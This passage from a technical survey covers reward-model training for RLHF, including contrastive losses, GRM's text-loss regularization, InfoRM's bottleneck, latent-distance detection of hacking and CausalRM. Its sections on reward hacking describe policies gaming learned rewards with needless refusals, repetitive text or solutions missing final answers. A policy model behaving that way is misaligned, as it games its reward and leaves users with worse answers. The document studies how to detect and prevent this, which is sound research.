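To steer Llama 3, the researchers averaged the hidden states of 20 answers that annotators had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. As the model wrote, a search procedure favoured continuations with hidden states similar to this average. The researchers compared this with a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the same 20 answers, with the search guided by the model's own confidence. GPT-4 preferred the steered answers in 54.8% of cases for helpfulness and 60.8% for complexity. The reported improvements of 9.6% and 21.6% are the differences between the two models' win rates. The study did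 not test steering with the hidden states of a standard reward model, so the results don't show that the contrastive loss caused the improvements.

### Positive pairs from dropout

A positive pair can also consist of two copies of the same answer. In *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) passed the same text through the network twice with dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero, so the two passes gave slightly different hidden states. They adapted two existing contrastive methods, SimCSE and SwAV.

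In the SimCSE version, the positive pair is the two copies of one answer, and every other answer in the batch is a negative. For answer k, the loss is

−log [ e^(s(k, k′)/τ) / Σ_j e^(s(k, j′)/τ) ]

where s(k, j′) is the cosine similarity between the first copy of answer k and the second copy of answer j. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the nearest answers. Suppose τ is 0.1, the two copies have a similarity of 0.95, and the batch contains one other answer. If the other answer's similarity is 0.5, the loss is only 0.01, but at 0.9 it is 0.47. The loss therefore pushes hardest on answers that are almost alike, a case in which the standard loss tends to change the backbone little. NormBT tackles the same weakness by reweighting the comparisons.

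The SwAV version also uses two copies of one answer as the positive pair, but compares them through a set of learned cluster centres. It measures how closely each copy's hidden state matches each centre, then trains the network to predict one copy's cluster assignment from the other copy. Two different answers can belong to the same cluster, so the loss doesn't push every answer away from every other.

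Neither loss uses the preference labels, so SimCSE pushes two good answers apart just as it does a good and a bad one. A second version of each method uses the labels by replacing the single hidden state with the difference h_chosen − h_rejected. The positive pair is two dropout copies of the same difference. With SimCSE, the differences from other comparisons are the negatives. Pushing these differences apart partly opposes the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes every difference along w. The two losses are still compatible because h has thousands of dimensions, so differences can share a component along w and vary in other directions.

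Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on human comparisons of chatbot answers (Helpful-Harmless) and of summaries. They also tested the models on WebGPT and SHP, two datasets outside the training distribution. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Added loss | Helpful-Harmless | Summaries | WebGPT | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 73.2 | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| SwAV | 74.1 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 53.1 |
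| SwAV on differences | 73.6 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| SimCSE | 74.6 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 53.7 |
| SimCSE on differences | 73.8 | 73.4 | 62.1 | 54.3 |

The gains are at most 0.9 points on familiar data and 2.6 on unfamiliar data, and even the best SHP score is close to guessing. Changing the number of SwAV clusters moved Helpful-Harmless accuracy between 72.3% and 74.1%, a wider range than any gain on that dataset. The new models were also trained with the ranking loss on the dropout copies, so some of the improvement may come from the extra copies rather than the contrastive term. Too much dropout reduced accuracy to about chance, with 49% at a rate of 0.5.

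Chen and colleagues' plain model scored higher on Helpful-Harmless than either of Nath and colleagues' models, despite using an older backbone. The two papers may have used different held-out sets, but the gap suggests that Nath and colleagues' baseline was weak.

Policies trained on the new reward models did better in head-to-head tests, mostly judged by GPT-4. The SimCSE policy beat the standard one on 66 of 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and lost on 7. On helpfulness, it won 35 and lost 21. On a benchmark of difficult requests, the new policies won 54% to 57% of comparisons, but their answers were 7% to 17% longer, which the judge may have rewarded.

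### A hidden state for a whole comparison

*LRHP* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) trains a single hidden state to represent a comparison, whereas Chen and colleagues used the difference between two hidden states. A Llama 3 model reads both answers and then a special marker, and a classifier uses the hidden state at the marker to predict which answer was preferred. These hidden states are intended for use in other tasks, and the method does not add a loss to an ordinary reward model. The model was trained on 849,000 comparisons labeled by people, other models and automatic rules.

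The hidden states can be used to find existing comparisons that resemble a small target set. Wang and colleagues selected the comparisons whose hidden states were most similar to those of 4,000 Helpful-Harmless examples. Training a reward model on this selection before training it on Helpful-Harmless raised its accuracy on helpfulness from 70.5% to 75.1%. Random selection gave 71.2%. Selecting with the hidden states of a pretrained Llama 3 with no further training gave 73.0%, so the pretrained features were enough for more than half the gain.

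Another use is to predict how much better the chosen answer is. This did need new human labels, so four students rated the margin for 3,200 comparisons. The model was trained on 3,000 of them, and its predictions then had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the students' ratings.

### Why a random reward head distorts pretrained features

Pretrained features can also help reward models outside language. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a game-playing agent to imitate human players and reused its features in a reward model. The reward model ranked more than 90% of test pairs correctly after training on about 100 comparisons generated by a program. Reward models built on random projections of the game images did worse at every data size.

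Training a new head can damage such features. Suppose a backbone computes a single feature h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ is the quality of an answer's explanation and x₂ is the quality of its code. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and people value both qualities equally. The score is r = w·h, so the correct head is w = 1. None of the training answers contains code, so x₂ is always 0 during training.

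If only the head trains, enough comparisons bring w to 1, and the score is correct for code too. If the backbone also trains and the head starts at w = 0.2, w and b₁ both change until their product is 1. With very small training steps, b₁² − w² stays constant, so training ends with b₁ ≈ 1.26 and w ≈ 0.79. b₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1. An answer with an explanation of quality 0.9 and no code then scores 0.90, while one with code of quality 1 and no explanation scores only 0.79, even though people would prefer it.

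Training changed the feature on the training inputs and the head adapted to the changed feature, but together they give wrong outputs on other inputs. If the head had started at 1, the backbone would not have needed to change. Training a second output that depends on the same h, such as next-token prediction, would limit the change in b₁, so more of the adjustment would happen in w.

### Keeping the language-model head

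Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, built this second output into the reward model. Engineers usually discard the language-model head, the layer that predicts the next token, when they attach a reward head. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps both heads on the same hidden states and minimizes

total loss = (1 − α) · Bradley–Terry loss + α · text loss

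The default α is 0.01, or 0.001 when the reward head is a single linear layer. Let π(answer) be the probability that the language-model head gives to an answer, and let π₀ be the same probability under the original model. With β = 0.1, the three versions of the text loss are:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT):** −log σ(β log π(chosen))
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO):** −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])
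- **DPO without a reference model:** −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)])

The SFT version is almost the ordinary language-model training loss multiplied by β. For example, if a chosen answer has a log-probability of −150, the text loss is about 15, and multiplying by α reduces its contribution to 0.15. The other term contributes 0.69 when the two answers in a comparison have tied scores.

Yang and colleagues derive these losses by considering an adversary that searches for answers with high scores while staying close to the original model. They add the adversary's best result to the reward model's loss. This best result has an exact formula in terms of the adversary's answer probabilities, and under certain assumptions the formula becomes an SFT loss on those probabilities. The DPO loss comes instead from rewriting part of the Bradley–Terry loss in terms of the same probabilities. GRM then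 replaces the adversary with a separate language-model head, so lowering the text loss doesn't necessarily lower what an adversary could gain. The argument therefore motivates the design but doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Gains at three training-set sizes

The main experiments used Gemma 2B and comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two out-of-distribution tests, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. For the two larger sizes, the paper states which version of GRM it used, the one with the SFT loss.

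| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Standard loss | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Standard loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
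| 400,000 | Standard loss | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 preference pairs, adapting the backbone rather than freezing it improved accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on HHH-Alignment from 68.8% to 65.1%. Feature distortion predicts this pattern, although MT-Bench showed no such drop. With more data, adapting the backbone was better on all three tests. The frozen model barely improved on familiar data with 50 times as many pairs, so its features lacked information needed to predict the preferences.

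GRM beat the standard loss at every size, with the largest gains on HHH-Alignment. The three text losses performed similarly with 400,000 pairs. With 40,000 pairs, SFT reached 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 76.6% for DPO without a reference model and 71.6% for full DPO. An ensemble of three standard reward models scored 72.2%.

Two control experiments help explain the gains. In one, Yang and colleagues replaced the text loss with a term that raised the scores of chosen answers. This term affects the hidden states only through the score, and it gave no consistent improvement with 40,000 preference pairs. In the other, they applied the text loss to web pages, books and scientific papers, which contain no preference labels. HHH-Alignment accuracy was 74.5% with 40,000 pairs and 79.2% with 400,000. Preserving general language ability therefore accounts for about half the gain with 40,000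 pairs and most of it with 400,000. With few pairs, training on the text of the chosen answers appears to provide an additional benefit.

The researchers did not measure how far the hidden states moved, so the evidence for preservation is indirect. GRM also had a two-layer reward head in these tests, while the standard model had a linear one. They also tested GRM with a linear head on RewardBench, where it averaged 71.5 with 400,000 pairs, compared with 68.2 for the standard loss. With Mistral 7B, GRM scored 79.5 and the standard loss scored 76.3.

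RewardBench results with 40,000 pairs are harder to interpret. On Mistral 7B, GRM raised the Reasoning score from 57.9 to 82.5, but label smoothing alone raised it to 79.7, and adding a margin to the standard loss lowered it to 43.6. One run per method cannot establish the size of an effect when small changes to the loss change the score this much.

Later work also raises doubts about the baseline. Xie and colleagues trained a Gemma model with the standard loss, a tuned learning rate and only 80,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. Its average RewardBench score (72.2) was slightly higher than that of GRM, which used five times as much data. The training procedures differ, so this result doesn't establish which method is better, but it shows that tuning the standard loss can matter as much as adding a text loss.

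### Optimizing against the regularized model

Yang and colleagues also tested whether GRM resists reward hacking. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback replaced human judges, and its scores are called gold scores. The researchers used this model to label 20,000 comparisons, then trained the reward models under test on them.

In the first test, each reward model picked the best of up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With Mistral 7B as the backbone, the answers GRM picked averaged a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the standard model. In the second test, the researchers used the reward models to train a policy with no penalty for moving away from the original language model. The gold score began to fall early under the standard reward models while the learned score kept rising, whereas both scores rose under GRM. When the researchers flipped 25%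 of the training labels at random, gold scores under GRM still peaked above 1.0 and showed no large decline.

The gold model is built on Mistral 7B. Reward models with the same pretraining tend to agree, so a method that preserves Mistral's features may agree with the gold model partly for that reason. GRM also did better with Gemma, where this explanation does not apply. GPT-4o preferred the answers of policies trained with GRM in 68 of 100 cases for the Gemma reward model and 73 of 100 for the Mistral one, but no people judged these answers.

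### When to separate and when to preserve

A contrastive loss should help most when a decisive difference between answers is small in the pretrained features and the labels are reliable. Mathematics fits both conditions, since one wrong step can spoil a solution that otherwise looks correct, and checking the final answer gives a fairly reliable label. A wrong label could do more harm than under the standard loss, because Nath and colleagues' method applies the label at many tokens of an answer. They did not test noisy labels. SimCSE avoids this problem by ignoring the labels, but it also separates answers that differ only in unimportant ways.

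A text loss should help most when comparisons are few or noisy and the reward model will face unfamiliar inputs. It relies on the pretrained features being good enough to keep. When they are not, a strong text loss limits how much the model can improve them, and freezing the backbone prevents any change. Raising the text loss's weight α to 0.1 hurt GRM's out-of-distribution accuracy.

A network can enlarge one difference while preserving the features it needs to predict text, so the two kinds of loss do not strictly conflict. GRM's DPO versions do some of both, because they train the language-model head to separate chosen from rejected answers. None of these studies combined a contrastive loss on the hidden states with GRM's text loss.

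All of these experiments used backbones from 2023 and 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size on current backbones. A 2026 comparison, covered in the next section, still used goal-conditioned reward models as a baseline.

Preserving a backbone's features can also preserve its biases. For example, Christian and colleagues found different values in reward models built on Llama and Gemma. If those biases depend on features that also help to predict text, GRM's text loss would preserve them. Training GRM on both backbones with the same comparisons would show whether the difference in values shrinks more slowly than under the standard loss.

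## Limiting what the features may carry

A reward head cannot reward a property that its input features don't encode, so several methods remove information from the features or from the score. They differ mainly in how they decide what to remove.

### Removing a feature named in advance

*ODIN* (2024) targets one feature, answer length. Its reward model has two heads, one for quality and one for length. Engineers discard the length head before policy training, so the reward comes only from the quality head. Policies trained this way reached a better trade-off between quality and length than earlier policies tuned with a larger budget. This held for both training algorithms tested, PPO and ReMax.

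Wang, Zhao and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to other features, such as sycophantic phrases, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* recounts. Their penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The training code sorts answers into groups by the unwanted feature, for example into bins of length, and the penalty grows as the groups' distributions move apart. For scores a from one group and b from another,

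MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where E is an average over random draws and k measures the similarity of two scores. If k simply multiplies them, MMD² is the squared difference between the two groups' average scores.

Matching the groups can also remove information people want. Suppose 80% of long answers are right and 20% of short ones are. A perfect reward model that scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 would average 0.8 on long answers and 0.2 on short ones, for a penalty of 0.36. A model that gave every answer the same score would have no penalty.

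The greater limitation of both methods is that someone has to name the feature. Length was easy to name because the problem was well known. Removing a known feature can also shift the pressure to an unknown one, as happened when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length.

### An information bottleneck for comparisons

An information bottleneck keeps the information that predicts the preference label and discards as much else as possible, without needing a named feature. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea to reward models in *InfoRM*.

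InfoRM inserts a short latent vector s, typically of 128 numbers, between the hidden state h and the score. For each entry of s, a linear layer on h outputs a mean m and a standard deviation v. During training, the entry is a random draw:

s = m + v · ε

where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. A small network then computes the score from s. If the means for two answers differ by much less than v, the noise hides the difference, so v controls how much the entry can reveal.

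Let X be the two answers in a comparison, S their latent vectors and Y the label. The mutual information I(S; Y) is the amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The aim is to maximize

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

The second term is the information that S holds about the answers beyond what the label already reveals, and β sets how heavily to penalize it. Neither term can be computed directly, so Miao and colleagues derive a bound that can:

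1. The network computes S from the answers alone, without seeing the label. It follows that I(X; S | Y) = I(X; S) − I(S; Y), which is never more than I(X; S). Penalizing I(X; S) instead therefore gives a lower bound on the objective.
2. I(S; Y) is the initial uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once S is known. For any predictor q, the average of −log q(Y | S) is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty. Choosing the Bradley–Terry model as q turns this average into the usual preference loss. The initial uncertainty does not depend on the network and drops out.
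3. I(X; S) is an average KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the distribution of s for one input and the distribution of s over all inputs. The latter is hard to compute, so a standard normal distribution takes its place, which can only make the average larger.

Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + β · (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

Each answer's KL term is a sum over the entries of s, and one entry contributes

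½ (m² + v² − 1 − log v²)

An entry with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 contributes ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 0.82 nats. An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 contributes nothing, because it is noise with the same distribution for every answer. With β = 0.1, the first entry adds 0.082 to the loss. Storing a property in it lowers the total loss only if the preference loss falls by more than that, so training should remove properties that don't help predict the labels.

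### What the bottleneck gained

Miao and colleagues ran a simulation in which a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. It labelled comparisons to train smaller reward models, which the researchers used to train a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. With a standard reward model, the policy's score from the smaller model rose while its score from the larger model fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels.

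They also trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human comparisons from Helpful-Harmless, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard model's policy and lost 12.0%. It won 49.0% and lost 19.5% against a policy trained with a KL penalty for moving away from the original language model.

The bottleneck barely changed accuracy on familiar comparisons (73.6% and 73.7% for helpfulness). On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 46.9%. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote shorter answers, which Miao and colleagues take as evidence that the bottleneck filtered out length. This evidence is indirect because a policy can write less for many reasons. A direct test would pad an answer and measure how the reward model's score changes.

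### Using the latent space to detect hacking

Miao and colleagues noticed that hacked answers tended to lie far from ordinary ones in InfoRM's latent space. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this observation into a detector and a training penalty. They take answers from the model before policy training, compute the average μ and covariance Σ of their latent vectors, and measure how far a new answer lies from them:

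distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures displacement in units of normal variation. If the entries are uncorrelated, a shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in an entry with a standard deviation of 0.1, but as 0.5 in an entry with a standard deviation of 1.

If the original answers' latent vectors follow a normal distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution. The detector can then flag answers that are farther out than, for example, 99% of the original ones would be. When the vectors have 128 entries, a typical original answer has a distance of about 11.3, and the cut-off is about 13. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of the policy's answers that the detector flags, and a rising share during training is a warning sign.

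The researchers checked the link between distance and hacking on four language models and fifteen datasets. GPT-4 identified hacked answers using a list of common patterns, including needless refusals and repetitive text. These answers were consistently further out than the policy's other answers, but in a standard reward model's hidden states, outliers were often not hacked. The detector is still unproven for kinds of hacking GPT-4 was not asked to look for.

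For policy training, the reward becomes

r(answer) − γ · distance

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual KL penalty restricts the probability of each token, whereas this one lets the wording change freely as long as the latent vector stays in its usual range. The table gives win and loss rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4, for policies trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

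| Backbone | Against InfoRM alone, helpfulness | Against InfoRM alone, harmlessness | Against InfoRM with KL penalty, helpfulness | Against InfoRM with KL penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

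The distance penalty's gains over no penalty were mostly in harmlessness, while its gains over the KL penalty were mostly in helpfulness. The latter fits the claim that the KL penalty restricts the policy too much. The KL penalty was still a strong baseline on harmlessness. With Qwen2.5, a standard reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM without one, winning 37.8% of comparisons and losing 29.7%. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM reversed that result.

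A large distance means that an answer is unusual, not necessarily bad. If the score were linear in s, an answer scoring three standard deviations above the original average would lie at a distance of at least 3. The penalty would therefore apply to any answer with an exceptionally high score, whether or not it deserved the score. It would also miss a bias within the usual range, such as a steady preference for somewhat longer answers.

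### CausalRM's two latent parts

InfoRM has one latent vector, and everything in it can affect the score. CausalRM, proposed in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, adds a second. The first vector, z_c, has 128 numbers and is meant to hold the causes of the preference. The second, z_nc, has 512 and is meant to hold everything else, such as length and style. Both are noisy in the same way as InfoRM's, but the reward head takes only z_c as input.

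With only the preference loss and a bottleneck, nothing would make the network use z_nc. A decoder therefore learns to reconstruct h from both vectors, so that z_nc can hold the discarded properties. A second head, the adversary, learns to predict the preferred answer from z_nc alone, while the rest of the network learns to make that prediction fail. A gradient reversal layer trains both sides in one pass by leaving z_nc unchanged on the way to the adversary and flipping the sign of the gradient on the way back.

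The full loss has five terms:

| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss on scores computed from z_c | 1 | Make z_c predict the preference |
| KL divergence of z_c from a standard normal | 0.001 | Limit what z_c holds |
| Squared error in reconstructing h | 0.001 | Keep the remaining information in the two vectors |
| KL divergence of z_nc from a standard normal | 0.001 | Stop z_nc from growing without limit |
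| Bradley–Terry loss of the adversary, using z_nc | −0.05 | Remove from z_nc what predicts the preference |

The backbone, encoder, reward head and decoder minimize the total loss. The adversary maximizes it, which means minimizing its own loss, because that loss has a negative weight in the total. An adversary can always reach a loss of log 2 by giving every answer the same score, so the rest of the network can't keep a well-trained adversary's loss above that value. Because the adversary is linear, z_nc may still predict the preference through a nonlinear combination of its entries, even if the adversary can do no better than guess.

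### Accuracy and policy training

The mathematics experiments reused Nath and colleagues' automatically labelled training pairs, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the backbone. The dialogue experiments used human comparisons from Helpful-Harmless and Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares CausalRM with the standard, goal-conditioned and InfoRM models, with results averaged over three runs. The first four columns give percentage accuracy on comparisons, and the last two give the share of problems solved by policies trained on each reward model.

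| Reward model | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, unfamiliar | Dialogue, familiar | Dialogue, unfamiliar | Policy, familiar | Policy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| Goal-conditioned | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

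CausalRM has the best average in every column, by 1.2 to 2.6 points in accuracy and 1.1 to 1.5 in problems solved. It did not score highest on every test; on the difficult MATH problems, for instance, the standard model reached 60.2% and CausalRM 58.4%.

The goal-conditioned loss had earlier come out ahead on all seven mathematics sets, but here it was less accurate than the standard loss on five of them. It still produced much better policies, so accuracy on fixed comparisons was a poor guide to how useful a reward model was in training.

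InfoRM's policies did far worse than the model they started from, which solved 66.9% of familiar problems and 80.0% of unfamiliar ones. They often wrote incomplete solutions without the boxed final answer that the grading program checks. This is a clear case of reward hacking under a method designed to prevent it, though the settings may be partly responsible. InfoRM ran with a KL weight of 0.1, the value its developers recommended for dialogue, while CausalRM used 0.001. A separate analysis of CausalRM's settings lists 0.01 among the extreme values that lowered accuracy, and InfoRM's weight was ten times higher than that.

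Only language models judged the dialogue answers. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, CausalRM's policy beat the standard model's policy in 54.8% of comparisons on familiar prompts and lost in 12.1%. Against the goal-conditioned model's policy, it won 42.3% and lost 16.1%. Two other language models, used as a check, also favoured CausalRM over every baseline on average.

### Tests for length, a planted phrase and edited answers

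To test whether length affected the scores, the researchers sorted correct mathematics solutions into bins by length and averaged the normalized scores in each bin. If length had no effect, the averages should be equal. Their standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.14 for InfoRM. ODIN and the MMD penalty, which both received length as the named feature, had standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.09. The baselines scored long solutions lower, the opposite of the usual bias towards length.

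The sycophancy test used the training data described earlier, in which most chosen answers and few rejected ones began with a planted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:". In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of both chosen and rejected answers, so it no longer predicted which answer was chosen. The phrase is a stock opening that doesn't flatter the user or agree with an opinion, so the test measures dependence on a fixed string more than sycophancy in general.

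The researchers also edited the final answers of mathematics solutions without changing the working. A good reward model should lower the score when a right answer becomes wrong and raise it when a wrong answer becomes right. The table shows accuracy on the planted-phrase test, how much that accuracy changed from the same model trained and tested without the phrase, and the share of answer edits that moved the score in the expected direction.

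| Reward model | Phrase test, familiar | Phrase test, unfamiliar | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2 (−11.4) | 53.9 (−5.8) | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| Goal-conditioned | 62.2 (−8.9) | 56.9 (−3.8) | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| InfoRM | 66.8 (−4.0) | 57.3 (−2.5) | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 70.6 (−1.7) | 61.2 (−1.1) | 86.1% | 86.6% |

If the phrase test added the phrase to each answer independently, exactly one answer had it in 42% of pairs. A model that judged those pairs by the phrase alone would get half of them right. If it was as accurate as the clean standard model on the rest, it would score about 62% overall. The standard model scored slightly lower, so it appears to have relied heavily on the phrase. CausalRM stayed close to its clean accuracy of 72.3%, so the phrase had little effect on its judgments.

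ODIN and the MMD penalty scored 66.7% and 67.1% on the familiar phrase test, about the same as InfoRM, even though both were given the feature to remove. Either specifying the feature is not enough, or these versions were poorly tuned. ODIN was designed to handle length, and the CausalRM paper adapted it to handle a phrase.

The answer edits are the most persuasive of the three tests. Correcting a wrong answer without changing the faulty working makes the solution inconsistent, so a model that only checked for consistency would often lower the score. CausalRM raised the score in 86.6% of cases. InfoRM responded as expected in fewer than a third, so its strong bottleneck may have discarded much of the information about the final answer. That would also help explain why policies trained with it stopped writing a final answer.

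### Which parts of CausalRM mattered

The researchers removed one part of CausalRM at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, unfamiliar | Phrase test, familiar | Phrase test, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |
| No reconstruction | 68.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 58.6 |
| No adversary | 67.0 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
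| No KL term on z_c | 67.3 | 81.1 | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| No KL term on z_nc | 64.0 | 81.6 | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| Neither KL term | 60.4 | 74.6 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

Every removal lowered accuracy, and removing the adversary also raised the variation with length from 0.03 to 0.13. The bottleneck on z_c had almost no effect on the familiar phrase test, so something else made the model ignore the phrase there. Removing the KL term on z_nc hurt performance on familiar data more than any other single change. The reward head does not receive z_nc, so the effect must reach the score through the shared backbone and encoder training. This suggests that some of CausalRM's benefit comes from steadier training rather than from sorting features into the right part.

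The study also reports results for a version without the split, but they match, to the last digit on every test, those of the InfoRM baseline, which had the much stronger KL weight. No reported experiment compares one latent vector with two at the same KL weight, so the value of splitting the features is unknown.

### When a spurious feature predicts the label

In both InfoRM and CausalRM, a feature counts as relevant if it helps predict the training labels. A spurious feature that does so also counts as relevant, and it may predict the labels better than a genuine reason for the preference does.

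If the planted phrase appears in 80% of chosen training answers and 20% of rejected ones, knowing which answers have it provides about 0.32 nats of information about the label. A genuine feature that picks the chosen answer 70% of the time provides only 0.08. Suppose InfoRM encodes the phrase in one entry, with mean 1 when it is present, mean −1 when it is absent, and standard deviation 0.5. At β = 0.1, this entry adds 0.16 to the loss across the two answers. With no other useful features, a score equal to the entry lowers the preference loss by about 0.27, so encoding the phrase reduces the total loss. If a stronger bottleneck left room for only one of the two features, the model would tend to lose the genuine one.

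CausalRM's adversary makes the problem worse in principle. It removes from z_nc whatever predicts the label, including the phrase. The reconstruction term rewards the network for keeping the phrase somewhere, and the adversary penalises it only in z_nc. The loss therefore favours putting a predictive spurious feature in z_c, the part that determines the score. A property that doesn't predict the label can stay in z_nc, but it was less of a threat to begin with.

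Yet in the experiment CausalRM was largely insensitive to the phrase, and removing the adversary made it more sensitive. This may be because the reversed gradient also changes the backbone. A linear adversary can quickly pick up a fixed phrase at the start of an answer, so the backbone may learn to encode the phrase less strongly everywhere, including in what reaches z_c. If so, CausalRM discourages features that are easy to read, on the unstated assumption that spurious features are easier to read than genuine ones. This explanation is untested, because the researchers did not probe z_c and z_nc for the phrase or answer length.

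The phrase test can't show whether the method distinguishes causes from correlates, because its designers already knew that the phrase was spurious. Another group of annotators might really prefer answers that open with the phrase, yet produce exactly the same comparisons. Training on those comparisons with the same random seed would produce the same reward model, but ignoring the phrase would now be a mistake. A fairer test would plant two equally simple features, make only one of them a real reason for the preference, and check whether the method keeps the right one. The answer edits come closest to this, since they show that CausalRM kept a genuine feature. But the final answer determined the label in those training data, so CausalRM could keep it without distinguishing a cause from a correlate.

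CausalRM acknowledges that recovering true causes from preference data alone is an open problem. It assumes that genuine and spurious factors can be separated, and proves that, under further conditions, z_c can recover the genuine ones up to an invertible transformation. The proof needs data from several environments, such as different websites, where the spurious factors vary but the causes of preference stay the same. It also requires z_c to have the same distribution in every environment. CausalRM's loss uses no environment labels and has no term that enforces this condition, so the theorem does not apply to the models in the experiments.

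The planted phrase violates another of the theorem's assumptions, that the spurious factors add no information about the preference once the genuine ones are known. Because the researchers added the phrase according to the label, it still helps predict which answer won unless the genuine factors determine the result of every comparison.

Methods that name a feature use information that is not in the comparisons, because a person has said that the feature should not count. Data from several environments could provide such information without anyone naming a feature, but someone would still have to judge that people's reasons for their preferences were the same in all of them.

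## Extra labels that say which features matter

Annotators can supply some of this missing information while they compare answers. They can rate an answer's correctness, judge which answer is clearer, name the feature that decided their choice, or report that two answers are equally good. These labels indicate which features should change the score and which should not. Similarity queries also add information that plain comparisons lack, but they show only which items seem alike.

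### Attribute scores

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one backbone on comparisons and on ratings of single answers for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Their model, SMORM, has two linear heads. One computes the usual score w·h, and the other computes one number per attribute. The loss is

loss = −log σ(w·h_chosen − w·h_rejected) + Σ (v_k·h − a_k)²

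where a_k is the rating for attribute k and v_k is the weight vector that predicts it. The rated answers need not be the compared ones.

The squared error pushes h along every v_k, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss pushes it only along w. The backbone therefore has to encode all the rated attributes, including any that it doesn't need to predict the comparisons. But the ratings don't determine which attributes the preference head uses. For example, ratings of correctness and length on varied answers would make the backbone encode both, but w could still put all its weight on length if the longer answer was also the correct one in every comparison.

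Zhang and colleagues argue that each head improves the other, and support this with two theorems. The first assumes that the hidden states are bounded and vary in every direction. It also assumes that chosen answers get, on average, at least as high a total from the attribute head as rejected ones. Once both heads have converged, every answer then satisfies

average attribute score ≥ c · preference score − ε

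for constants c and ε that are not negative. A high preference score therefore guarantees some minimum attribute score. However, bounded scores always satisfy such an inequality if ε is large enough, and the theorem does not establish that ε is small. Nor does a higher minimum imply a higher attribute score. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, preference scores of 2 and 3 guarantee averages of at least 0 and 0.5, but the actual averages could be 1.5 and 0.6.

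According to the second theorem, joint training gives both heads a lower expected squared error than separate training, given enough data. The theorem assumes that one setting of the backbone is correct for both tasks, so labels of either kind help to estimate it. If the ratings are biased, that assumption fails and joint training could make the preference head worse.

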